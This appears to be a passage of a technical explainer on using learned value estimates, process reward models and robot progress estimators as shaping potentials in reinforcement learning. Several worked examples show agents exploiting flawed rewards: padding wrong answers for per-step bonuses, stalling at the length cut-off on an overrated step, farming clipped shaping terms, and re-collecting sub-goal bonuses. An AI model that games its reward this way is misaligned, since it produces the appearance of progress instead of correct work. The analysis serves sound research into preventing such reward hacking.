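# Learned progress estimators and process reward models as shaping potentials

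## What are progress estimators, process reward models and shaping potentials?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way so that the agent learns faster. In potential-based reward shaping, every situation has a score, called the potential, and the extra reward is the change in that score from one situation to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that extra rewards of this form leave the agent's best behaviour unchanged. They built their potentials by hand, from distances to a goal or from subgoals already reached. Today a neural network often computes the score. It may be a process reward model, which scores a language model's partial solutions, or a progress estimator, which estimates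 from camera images how far a robot has got with its task.

### Four steps and one reward

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their grading of mathematical reasoning with a school problem: find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. A language model might write:

1. Call the numerator x; the denominator is then 3x − 7.
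2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying, 5x = 6x − 14.
4. Hence x = 14.

Reinforcement learning treats this as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities for moving from one state to another, a reward for each move and a discount factor. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual definitions for text, in which the state is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next step. Appending the step to the text always gives the same next state, so the only randomness is in the choice of step. Here s₀ is the problem alone, s₁ is the problem followed by step 1, and so on up to s₄, the finished solution, where the episode ends.

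A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, which gives each possible next step a probability. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each multiplied by the discount factor γ (a number from 0 to 1) once for every step of delay. For a four-step episode, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the fourth step adds 0.729 to the return. Setlur and colleagues do not discount rewards (γ = 1), so a solution's return is 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

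The value of a state, V(s), is the average return the policy collects from that state onward. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the average return if the policy first takes action a in that state and then continues as usual. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no discounting, both are probabilities of success. Suppose the model finishes correctly in 60% of its attempts from s₂, so V(s₂) = 0.6. Five times in eight it writes the correct step 3, from which it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise it forgets to double the 7, writes 5x = 6x − 7, and succeeds only 10% of the time. The two steps therefore have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.1, and their weighted average is V(s₂). The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state, which is +0.3 for the correct step and −0.5 for the mistake. Because a step of text leads to exactly one new state, the advantage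 here is the change in the probability of success from before the step to after it.

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state. It is hard to find when the only reward is the outcome reward at the end. If the model makes the slip at step 3 and answers 7, it receives 0 for the whole solution, including the two correct steps. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of rule-based answer checkers, because most give feedback only after the last step, which is too sparse to refine the steps in between. The problem is worse for robots. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a success signal does not distinguish an action that moves the task forward from one that changes nothing or undoes earlier work. In long tasks, successes are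 so rare that the robot makes many decisions before it gets any useful feedback. These problems motivate the search for denser rewards.

### Three learned scores and what their numbers mean

A value estimate is a learned prediction of V. The standard way to get training data for it is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes a partial solution several times and the correct answers are counted. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines the estimate as the number of correct completions from a step divided by the total number of completions from it. If five of eight completions from s₂ reach 14, the label for s₂ is 0.625, close to the true value of 0.6. A network then learns to predict such labels from the text alone. The labels depend on the model that wrote the completions as well as on the text, since a stronger model would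 reach the right answer from more of the bad prefixes and a weaker one would miss it from more of the good ones.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, originally for correctness. Lightman and colleagues hired people to label each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that are technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. Their training set, PRM800K, holds 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained the PRM only on the steps up to the first mistake. It gives each step a probability of being correct, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. For example, step scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97 give a solution score of about 0.89. On 500 held-out test problems, the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions was correct 78.2% of the time. Lightman and colleagues did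 not train the solution-writing model against the PRM, so this result is only weak evidence of how the score behaves once a model is optimised for it.

Human labels are expensive, so many groups have trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels, which depend on whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step rather than on whether the step itself is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of Monte Carlo label, both computed from eight completions per step. The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does. If the model recovers from the slip at step 3 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight completions recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the hard label would mark this wrong step as correct more often than not.

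The same team, at Alibaba's Qwen group, then compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first faulty step in a solution or declare it free of faults. The PRM trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples had an average F1 of 56.5 (F1 here combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones). With 860,000 samples, labels from a large language model acting as judge gave 46.5, and Monte Carlo labels gave 40.1. The order reversed when the task was to choose the best of eight finished solutions: Monte Carlo labels gave 65.9%, the judge's labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%. These gaps are much smaller than those on ProcessBench, and simple majority voting beat all three at 66.2%, so they are weak evidence about which labels are better.

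Zhang and colleagues attribute this to confusing whether a step is correct with how likely some model is to succeed from there. Monte Carlo labels measure the likelihood of success, so a PRM trained on them is to that extent a value estimator. Liu and colleagues note that a correct step need not raise the chance of a correct answer. Restating the equation, for example, is correct but makes no progress. A wrong step may also do little harm if the model catches it later, and so receive a good label. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), this mislabelling is worse with models that reflect on their own work. Monte Carlo labelling also takes a lot of computing; labelling close to a million steps took about 23,040 hours on A100 graphics processors. Outside mathematics, correctness itself is harder to judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier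 work, that when an agent acts in an environment, the correctness of a single action is rarely clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

Researchers disagree about whether a process reward should measure a step's correctness or how much the step raises the chance of reaching the answer. Lightman and colleagues favour correctness, partly because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. Setlur and colleagues argue for rewarding the rise in the chance of success, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to the answer.

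Progress estimators, the third kind, come mostly from robotics. They predict how far a state is towards completing the task. A common way to get labels is to take videos of successful demonstrations and assume that later frames are closer to completion than earlier ones. Applied to the four-step solution, this would give 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The method is attractive because no one has to judge progress, but the labels rise even when progress is lost. If a demonstrator drops the cup halfway and picks it up again, the labels keep rising through the drop.

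The robotics survey by Zhang and colleagues also classifies progress models by their output. Some score each state, some predict the change between two observations, and others only rank one state above another. This matters for shaping because a potential must assign a single number to each state, and changes predicted separately for each pair may not be consistent with any set of state scores. The survey adds that the same camera image can mean different amounts of progress depending on what happened before it. This problem does not arise in text, because the state already contains everything the model has written.

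### The theorem of 1999

Let Φ be a potential, that is, a function that gives each state one number. Potential-based shaping adds to the reward for every move from a state s to the next state s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the task's own discount factor. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is that the shaped task and the original task then have the same optimal policies, whatever function one chooses for Φ. This property is policy invariance. (It has conditions, among them that the terminal potential, the number given to the state in which an episode ends, is zero or a constant.)

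The four-step solution makes the reason visible. Take γ = 1 and let a learned value estimate serve as Φ, with 0.3 for the bare problem and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 after steps 1, 2 and 3. The finished solution gets 0 by rule. The four shaping terms are +0.2, +0.1, +0.3 and −0.9, and their sum is −0.3. The 0.5 enters once with a plus sign, when the model arrives at s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. So do the 0.6 and the 0.9. Only the two ends survive this cancellation, known as telescoping. For an episode of T steps the general identity is

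Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), summed over t = 0, …, T − 1.

Discounting does not change this sum. With γ = 0.9, the four terms become +0.15, +0.04, +0.21 and −0.9, and their discounted sum is still −0.3.

Suppose the learned score for the slip at step 3 is wrong: it is 0.95, higher than the score for the correct step. A third attempt makes the slip, then restates the faulty equation twice before answering. The table compares potential-based shaping with a per-step bonus, in which the model receives the score for every step before the last, with nothing subtracted.

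| Attempt | Scores before the last step | Shaping terms | Outcome reward plus shaping | Outcome reward plus bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.3, −0.9 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 + 2.0 = 3.0 |
| Slip at step 3 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.95 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.35, −0.95 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 + 2.05 = 2.05 |
| Slip, then two restatements | 0.5, 0.6, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | +0.2, +0.1, +0.35, 0, 0, −0.95 | 0 − 0.3 = −0.3 | 0 + 3.95 = 3.95 |

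With shaping, every attempt at this problem loses the same 0.3, so the right answer stays exactly 1 ahead of the wrong ones. The model gains 0.35 at the overrated step and loses it all at the end. With the bonus, the padded wrong answer earns the most of these attempts. A right answer with the same padding would earn even more, 4.8, so at this length the bonus mainly rewards filler. But each line that rests on the overrated equation earns 0.05 more than a line resting on the correct one, and after more than twenty such lines the extra reward exceeds the outcome reward. If the model may write that long, its best policy under the bonus is to get the sum wrong. Language models do find and exploit errors like this in practice.

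Telescoping deals with whole episodes, but the proof goes state by state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives it in a few lines. The optimal Q-value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state (the Bellman equation). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the Q-value of every action in a state, so the best action remains the best.

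Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, not only the optimal one, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. In s₂, the Q-values of 0.9 and 0.1 both fall by 0.6, to +0.3 and −0.5. These are the advantages worked out earlier, because Φ(s₂) equals V(s₂) here. He also explains that designers use value estimates as potentials because, if Φ were exactly the optimal value function, the optimal value in the shaped task would be zero everywhere and learning would be easy.

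Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any added reward that does not have this form may make some suboptimal policy look best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) restates this as a result about arbitrary dynamics and extends it to cases where the designer knows certain things about the dynamics. A per-step bonus can therefore be harmless in a particular task, but its form does not guarantee this. In the example above, it would be harmless if every solution had exactly four steps and the errors in the scores were small.

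### The bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) gave an early warning in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and then to drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, which Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward whenever it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty when it headed away.

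Klassen reduces the case to a short row of states in which each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns +100. If each move towards the goal earns an extra 3, a move forward earns +2 and a move back earns −1. The agent can then gain +1 from each forward-and-back pair indefinitely, so it has no reason to reach the goal. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move forward still earns +2 but a move back earns −4, so the pair totals −2, the same as without shaping. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) states the general point that no cycle through a sequence of states brings a net benefit from potential-based shaping. The fault in the bicycle reward was also in how the rewards added up. There was no measurement error, since the bicycle really was moving towards the goal each time the agent received the reward.

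When Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. Anyone could inspect this formula and see where it was inaccurate. Their proof assumes the potential is fixed before learning starts but doesn't require it to be accurate. A learned potential depends on a particular model's completions or on the timestamps of demonstrations, and nobody has a list of where it is wrong. Its designers may also retrain it while the policy is still learning. Many people who train against a PRM use its raw score as the reward instead of the difference in potential between successive states. These differences raise the question of whether the 1999 guarantee still holds for learned potentials and, if it does, how much protection it provides.

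## Can a wrong learned potential change which policy is best?

If the theorem's conditions hold, a learned potential cannot change which policies are optimal, even if it is wrong about every state. The conditions concern how the training code uses the scores, and ordinary implementations break several of them. When a condition fails, the total shaping reward is no longer the same for every policy. The formula for the leftover term shows which behaviour earns extra reward.

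### Accuracy is not a condition

In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, a wrong potential Φ doesn't change which policy is best if it is a fixed function of the state with values between −B and B. This holds even if Φ has nothing to do with progress. After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is at most γᵀB in size, so it shrinks towards zero as T grows. With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, it is below 0.00005 after 1,000 steps. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which is set before the agent acts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. If the starting state is random, the shift is the average of −Φ(s₀) over the starting states, which is also the same for every policy.

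Shaping shifts all returns equally, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Therefore, even if a neural network cannot represent the optimal policy, the best policy it can represent is the same with or without shaping.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the argument to scores from a language model. The model reads a short description of the state and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing its current sub-goal. The potential is this score times a constant. The paper checks the claim on a three-state task. Going forward leads from s₀ to s₁ and from there to s₂, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. Staying gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s₀. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go forward twice, for a discounted return of 0.9.

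They then computed the returns of all four deterministic policies under four potentials. The best return was 0.9 with a potential of zero everywhere, 0.71 with a potential of one everywhere, 1.4 with a sign-flipped potential, and −5.05 with an adversarial potential whose values were 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. Going forward twice was the best policy under all four.

This checks only the algebra and is not a training experiment. Hounwanou and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid world with a key and a door, but they switched the shaping off because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks. They also note that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, since the theorem covers which policy is best, not how soon the agent finds it.

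*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) builds on the same result. A small vision language model compares pairs of images and judges which is closer to the goal, and a network learns a potential from those judgements. The small model makes more mistakes than a large one would. Müller and Kudenko accept them because mistakes in a potential should only reduce the gain in learning speed, whereas using the same scores directly as the reward could teach the wrong behaviour.

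Potential-based shaping prevents errors in the potential from changing which policy is best, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward to which the shaping is added. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives both the potential and the outcome reward from one model. It treats a task as complete, and gives an outcome reward of 1, once the learned progress score reaches 0.95. A robot therefore receives the outcome reward in an unfinished state that the model wrongly scores at 0.96. Even with flawless shaping, the best policy under this reward will still steer the robot toward that state.

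### Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model

Language-model training usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model it began with, called the reference model. For a prompt x the objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where y is a complete solution, r(x, y) its total reward, and β the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The optimum here differs from the one in the 1999 theorem, because it leaves some probability on wrong answers. It has a closed form: the probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

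Shaping with γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero subtracts Φ(x) from the reward r(x, y) of every solution y. This multiplies every solution's weight by exp(−Φ(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. Suppose the reference model solves the fraction problem 30% of the time and β = 0.5. The optimal policy solves it 76% of the time, both with the original rewards of 1 and 0 and with the shaped rewards of 0.7 and −0.3. Differences in Φ(x) between prompts don't affect the optimal policy, because the weights are scaled separately for each prompt.

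The penalty does make training more sensitive to a leftover term that varies between solutions. Any undeserved reward d multiplies a solution's odds by exp(d/β), whereas without the penalty it can lift a wrong answer above a right one only if it exceeds the real difference in outcome reward. At β = 0.05, an extra 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4.

### The state in which an episode ends

In the three-state check, the best return of 0.71 under a potential of 1 everywhere looks wrong. This potential should have lowered the best return by exactly 1, from 0.9 to −0.1. The difference between 0.71 and −0.1 is 0.81, which equals γ²Φ(s₂), so the terminal state had kept its potential of 1. The episode has only two steps, too few for this term to vanish as Hounwanou and colleagues describe.

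The policy remained optimal only because the terminal potentials tested did not penalize finishing heavily enough. The best policy that never finishes alternates between going forward and going back, for a return of about −0.47. If the terminal state s₂ had a potential of −2, only twice the size of the reward, finishing would earn 0.9 − 1.62 = −0.72 (leaving out −Φ(s₀), which both policies share), so the agent would do better never to finish.

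Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the general case. For an episode that ends after N steps, the leftover term is

γᴺΦ(s_N).

The agent's actions influence where the episode ends, so this term can favour one policy over another. His example is a state with two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields 1000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 whenever an episode stops fixes this. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this works because each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, and no transition follows the last one to subtract its potential.

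This problem does not arise in the theory of infinite-horizon tasks, where an agent that enters a terminal state stays there forever. Each further step there gives a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s_N), and the discounted sum of these rewards exactly cancels the terminal potential left in the return. Training code normally ends the episode on arrival, so the agent never receives these rewards.

Setting the last shaping reward to zero, instead of the last potential, can still change which policy is best. Grześ had suggested this in earlier work, but the 2017 paper shows that it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state, γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), in the return, and the agent can influence that potential too. In the four-step solution, dropping the final shaping term leaves a total shaping reward of +0.6 for the right answer and +0.65 for the attempt with the overrated slip, so the gap between them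 falls from 1 to 0.95.

A constant terminal potential C does not change which policy is best when γ = 1 and every episode ends. With discounting, it adds γᴺC to the return, which depends on the episode length N. For C = 1 and γ = 0.99, finishing at step 50 instead of step 100 adds an extra 0.24 to the return, and a negative C would favour finishing later. Zero is the only constant guaranteed to preserve the best policy with or without discounting.

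Grześ notes that any state in which the code cuts an episode off, such as at a time limit, is also terminal for this purpose. For a language model, the limit is the maximum answer length. Suppose the model writes the overrated equation, which scores 0.95, and then fills the remaining space without answering. If the cut-off text keeps its score, the return is 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. Finishing from the correct equation succeeds 90% of the time, for an average return of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the model gets more reward by stalling on the wrong equation. Stalling gives a higher return whenever the score is higher than the chance of success, so the accuracy of the potential matters once the terminal condition fails. If the potential is zero at the cut-off, stalling returns −0.3, the same as any other failure.

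Algorithms that treat a time limit as an interruption are an exception. They add an estimate of the reward the agent would have collected after the limit. If that estimate comes from shaped rewards, it already includes the deduction of Φ(s_N), so setting the potential to zero would deduct it twice. The code has to keep both the potential and the estimate, or drop both.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of zero terminal potentials: if only the goal carries a reward, all episodes that miss it have the same return. A robot that brings a cup to within a centimetre of the shelf and a robot that never moves both get a return of −Φ(s₀). The method in that paper leaves the terminal potentials non-zero. But the equal returns follow directly from policy invariance, since the outcome reward does not distinguish between the two failures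 either.

Müller and Kudenko set the terminal potential to zero and cap the other potentials at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. The last step of a successful episode therefore always has a reward of at least 0.1. The cap is meant to keep this step attractive while the agent is still learning, but the theorem does not need it.

### The discount factor

The most natural way to pay for progress is to reward the plain change in score, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For an agent that maximises a discounted return, this is the wrong formula. Tan and colleagues derive what happens. The discounted sum splits into two parts:

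Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ), each summed over t = 0, …, T − 1.

An intermediate state sₜ appears once as an arrival, with weight γᵗ⁻¹, and once as a departure, with weight −γᵗ. The two weights do not cancel. Their sum is γᵗ⁻¹ − γᵗ = (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, so the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T), with the middle sum over t = 1, …, T − 1.

The middle term rewards the agent for time spent in high-scoring states. With γ = 0.99, each step in a state that scores 0.9 earns 0.009 before discounting. After discounting, a hundred such steps from the start of an episode add up to 0.57, and staying forever adds up to 0.9.

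Tan and colleagues conclude that the agent will move quickly to a state of high progress and stay there, and they report that their robots did stall in this way. The formula supports a narrower claim. The agent still prefers certain success to waiting, but its willingness to take a risk changes. Suppose a robot holds a peg above a hole, in a state that scores 0.9. An attempt to insert the peg succeeds with probability p and earns 1. If it fails, the robot loses the peg and the episode ends. The terminal potential is zero.

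| Reward | Value of attempting | Value of waiting for ever | Attempts if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | p | 0 | p > 0 |
| Plus 0.99·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | p − 0.9 | −0.9 | p > 0 |
| Plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | p − 0.9 | 0 | p > 0.9 |

With the correct formula, waiting loses 0.009 a step, which adds up to 0.9, the same amount the attempt loses. With plain differences, waiting loses nothing, so the robot attempts the insertion only if it is more than 90% sure of success. If the inserted peg kept a score of 1 and the lost peg a score of 0, the threshold would fall to 45%, still far from the correct threshold of zero.

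The opposite mistake is possible in language-model training, where γ is often 1. Someone who copies the textbook formula with γ = 0.99 into an undiscounted task is left with

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ) Σ Φ(sₜ),

again with a terminal potential of zero. Every intermediate step now costs 1% of its score. Fifty extra steps with scores around 0.8 cost 0.4, so a model may learn to skip checks that would have caught an error. Plain differences are the right formula for an undiscounted task, because the γ in the shaping reward has to match the γ in the return that the algorithm maximises.

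### Clipping and normalising

Training code often limits the size of rewards or rescales them to keep learning stable. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of shaping rewards that change during training, lists reward normalisation among the places where guarantees and practice often part ways. If the code replaces each shaping term Fₜ by an altered term F̃ₜ, the leftover is

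Σ γᵗ(F̃ₜ − Fₜ).

The effect on the best policy depends on whether the code alters the potential or the difference between potentials. Clipping the potential is harmless, since a clipped function of the state is still a function of the state. Hounwanou and colleagues restrict the language model's scores to the range from 0 to 1, and warn that the shaping stops being strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the raw outputs are malformed or fall outside that range. This warning seems misplaced, because if the same state always gets the same restricted score, the sum telescopes however often the restriction applies.

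Clipping the difference stops the shaping terms from cancelling. In the four-step solution, a limit of ±0.5 changes the right answer's last shaping term from −0.9 to −0.5, which leaves +0.4. The attempt with the overrated slip keeps +0.45, so the error in the score now affects the return. Tighter limits do more damage. Suppose the limit is ±0.2 and the score of the model's text rises from 0.3 to 0.9 in three steps, then falls back to 0.3 after one bad line. The rises add 0.6 and the fall subtracts only 0.2, for a net gain of 0.4. Repeating this three times earns more than a correct answer. Clipping all negative terms to zero recreates the bicycle reward, which rewards moving forward without penalizing moving back.

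Normalising usually means subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. Dividing all shaping terms by one fixed positive number doesn't change which policy is best, because it only rescales the potential. If the divisor changes during training, the effective potential changes too, which raises the same questions as retraining value estimates alongside the policy.

Subtracting an average m from the shaping term can change which policy is best in tasks that end. It adds −m to every step, so it changes the return of an undiscounted T-step episode by −mT, which depends on the episode's length. The average shaping term in the correct four-step solution is −0.3/4, or −0.075. Subtracting it adds 0.075 to each step, so if the average stayed there, twenty lines of padding would add 1.5 to the return. In a task that never ends, the subtraction would not affect which policy is best, because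 it would change every policy's return by the same amount, −m/(1 − γ). Language-model training often uses a variant that subtracts averages over a group of solutions to the same prompt. Its effects appear in the training results discussed later.

### What the score may depend on

The cancellation also requires that a state have the same potential when the agent leaves it as when it arrived. This fails if the score depends on something outside the state.

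A potential that depends on the action may change which policy is best. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) extends the potential to score state–action pairs, so the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but the starting term, −Φ(s₀, a₀), depends on the agent's first action. In every state, shaping lowers each action's Q-value by that action's score. The 2020 method therefore has the agent correct for the score when it chooses an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) likewise notes that such potentials must be removed from the final Q-values.

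Without that correction, even accurate scores can lead the agent to choose the wrong step. After step 2 of the fraction problem, the correct next step has a Q-value of 0.9 and the slip has 0.1. Suppose a model scores them almost perfectly, at 0.95 and 0.1. The shaped Q-values are then −0.05 and 0, so the agent prefers the slip. With text, a simple way to avoid this is to use the score for a step as the potential of the text that ends with that step, which makes the potential a function of the state.

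A potential can depend on the episode's history if the code treats that history consistently. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the potential on the list of states visited so far, with the shaping reward γΦ(hₜ₊₁) − Φ(hₜ). Each history has one score, so the intermediate scores cancel in the discounted sum. The progress score of Tan and colleagues also depends on history, because one of the three estimates it averages adds a predicted change to the previous score. Two identical camera images may therefore have different scores. If the code stores each score and uses the same number when the agent enters a state and when it leaves, every policy's return still shifts by −Φ(s₀).

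Randomness is a milder problem. A language model that scores the same state twice may return 0.7 and then 0.8, which leaves 0.1 in the sum of shaping rewards. If these errors are independent and their distribution depends only on the state, they average out, because the mean score is a function of the state. Rewards become noisier, but the best policy does not change. Storing and reusing the first score for each state removes the noise without extra model calls.

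Bahrpeyma's general rule is that the state must include everything the potential depends on, and the guarantee then applies to the task with that enlarged state. For example, a potential can use the current step of a plan if the state includes that step. If the potential uses the learner's own changing parameters, the state must include those too, and a result about that larger process does not carry over to the original task.

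The proof by Hounwanou and colleagues fails this test as written. They do include the current sub-goal g in the state, but their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g),

with the same g in both places. Their algorithm computes this reward first and only then checks whether the sub-goal is complete. Suppose the agent arrives in state sₜ, completes the old sub-goal and receives a new one. The arrival pays γᵗΦ(sₜ, old), and the next departure takes back γᵗΦ(sₜ, new). The sum over the episode is

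−Φ(s₀, g₀) + Σ γᵗ[Φ(sₜ, old) − Φ(sₜ, new)] + γᵀΦ(s_T, g),

where the middle sum runs over all the moments at which the sub-goal changes. The score measures closeness to completing the current sub-goal, so it is near 1 for a sub-goal just completed and usually low for the next. The middle term is then a bonus for every sub-goal completed.

Such a bonus can change the best policy. In a maze, for example, the plan might be to fetch a key, open a door and walk to the exit in 30 steps, while a side passage reaches the exit in 10 steps without the key. On the planned route, the agent completes the first two sub-goals at steps 10 and 20. Let γ = 0.99, let the score be 1 for a completed sub-goal and 0.1 for a new one, and let the terminal potential be zero. Without shaping, the side passage has a return of 0.91 and the planned route 0.75. Leaving out the starting term that both share, this shaping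 raises the planned route's return to 2.30 and leaves the side passage's at 0.91. If the planner later sets fetching the key as a sub-goal again, the agent can drop the key, pick it up and collect the bonus once more.

The paper's two tests could not have exposed this problem. The three-state task has no sub-goals. In the grid-world experiment, shaping was off, and the agent never got past its first sub-goal because the completion check did not recognise the wording of the language model's plans. A small change fixes the problem. If the shaping reward uses the new sub-goal on arrival, it becomes γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). Each pair of state and sub-goal then has one score, and the bonus disappears.

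### On a tree of texts, every step reward is a potential difference

In text generation, the state contains everything written so far, so only one sequence of steps leads to each state, and the possible texts form a tree that branches from the prompt. In a maze, by contrast, two routes can meet in the same place, and a robot can return to where it started. Because text has this tree structure, the formula for potential-based shaping restricts the reward much less than it appears to.

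Take any reward rₜ for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. Set Φ(s₀) = 0 and define the other potentials one after another by

Φ(sₜ₊₁) = (Φ(sₜ) + rₜ)/γ.

Then γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) = rₜ at every step. The definition is consistent because each text has only one predecessor. With γ = 1, the potential of a text is the sum of the rewards earned in reaching it.

The per-step bonus from the earlier example, which favoured padding, can therefore be written in this form. For the wrong answer with two restatements, the potentials are the running totals of its bonuses: 0.5, 1.1, 2.05, 3, 3.95 and, because the last step earned no bonus, 3.95 again for the finished solution. The finished right answer has a potential of 2. In this form, the bonus can change which policy is best only through these terminal potentials. If they were zero, the last step of the padded answer would receive a bonus of −3.95, and the padding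 would earn nothing in total.

Calling a step reward for text "potential-based" guarantees nothing unless the terminal potential is also fixed. In a maze, no potential can reward an agent for going round in a circle, as the bicycle reward did. In endless tasks, requiring Φ to be bounded also rules out some rewards, such as a constant bonus of b per step. That bonus needs potentials that grow without limit, and the term γᵀΦ(s_T) then approaches b/(1 − γ) instead of zero. The requirement rules out nothing for texts of limited length, because there are finitely many of them and so every potential is bounded.

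*Calculus on MDPs* calls an added reward finitely conservative if any two finite paths with the same start, end and length give the same total. Every added reward on a tree is finitely conservative, because no two different paths there have the same start and end. The paper calls an added reward conservative if all infinite paths from the same start give the same total. This stricter property, rather than the first, preserves optimal policies in every task. The paper also proves the converse, that only conservative rewards do this, for tasks where the agent could control which of several next states it reaches, as a model choosing its next step can.

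Those results assume discounting and endless paths, with a finished episode treated as a state that repeats forever. For undiscounted text, the equivalent condition is that all finished solutions to the same prompt must receive the same total added reward. If one solution gets 0.2 more than another, the added reward reverses their order in a task where the second is truly better by 0.1. When the outcome reward is either 1 or 0, differences in added reward smaller than 1 cannot make a wrong answer the best one for a model that can write any solution. They do make some correct solutions score higher than others, and with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, they shift probability among all solutions, correct and wrong.

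The test also applies to rewards that nobody derived from a potential. Bahrpeyma describes methods that spread a finished text's score over its tokens, the small pieces in which a language model writes, while keeping the total fixed. He classes them separately from shaping because they reassign an existing reward instead of adding one. But their changes to the original reward sum to zero for every finished text, so in undiscounted training they don't change which policy is best, even if the model's division of the score is unrelated to which tokens mattered.

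## What does a learned value estimate add if the best policy stays the same?

A value estimate can speed up or slow down the agent's search for the best policy. When outcome rewards are rare, the potential gives the agent an early guess at which actions are good. How much this guess helps depends on the learning algorithm. In the kind of training most common for language models, it helps less than one might expect from the number of extra rewards.

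### A fixed potential is a starting guess

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its Q-values all start higher by Φ(s). The errors that drive their updates are

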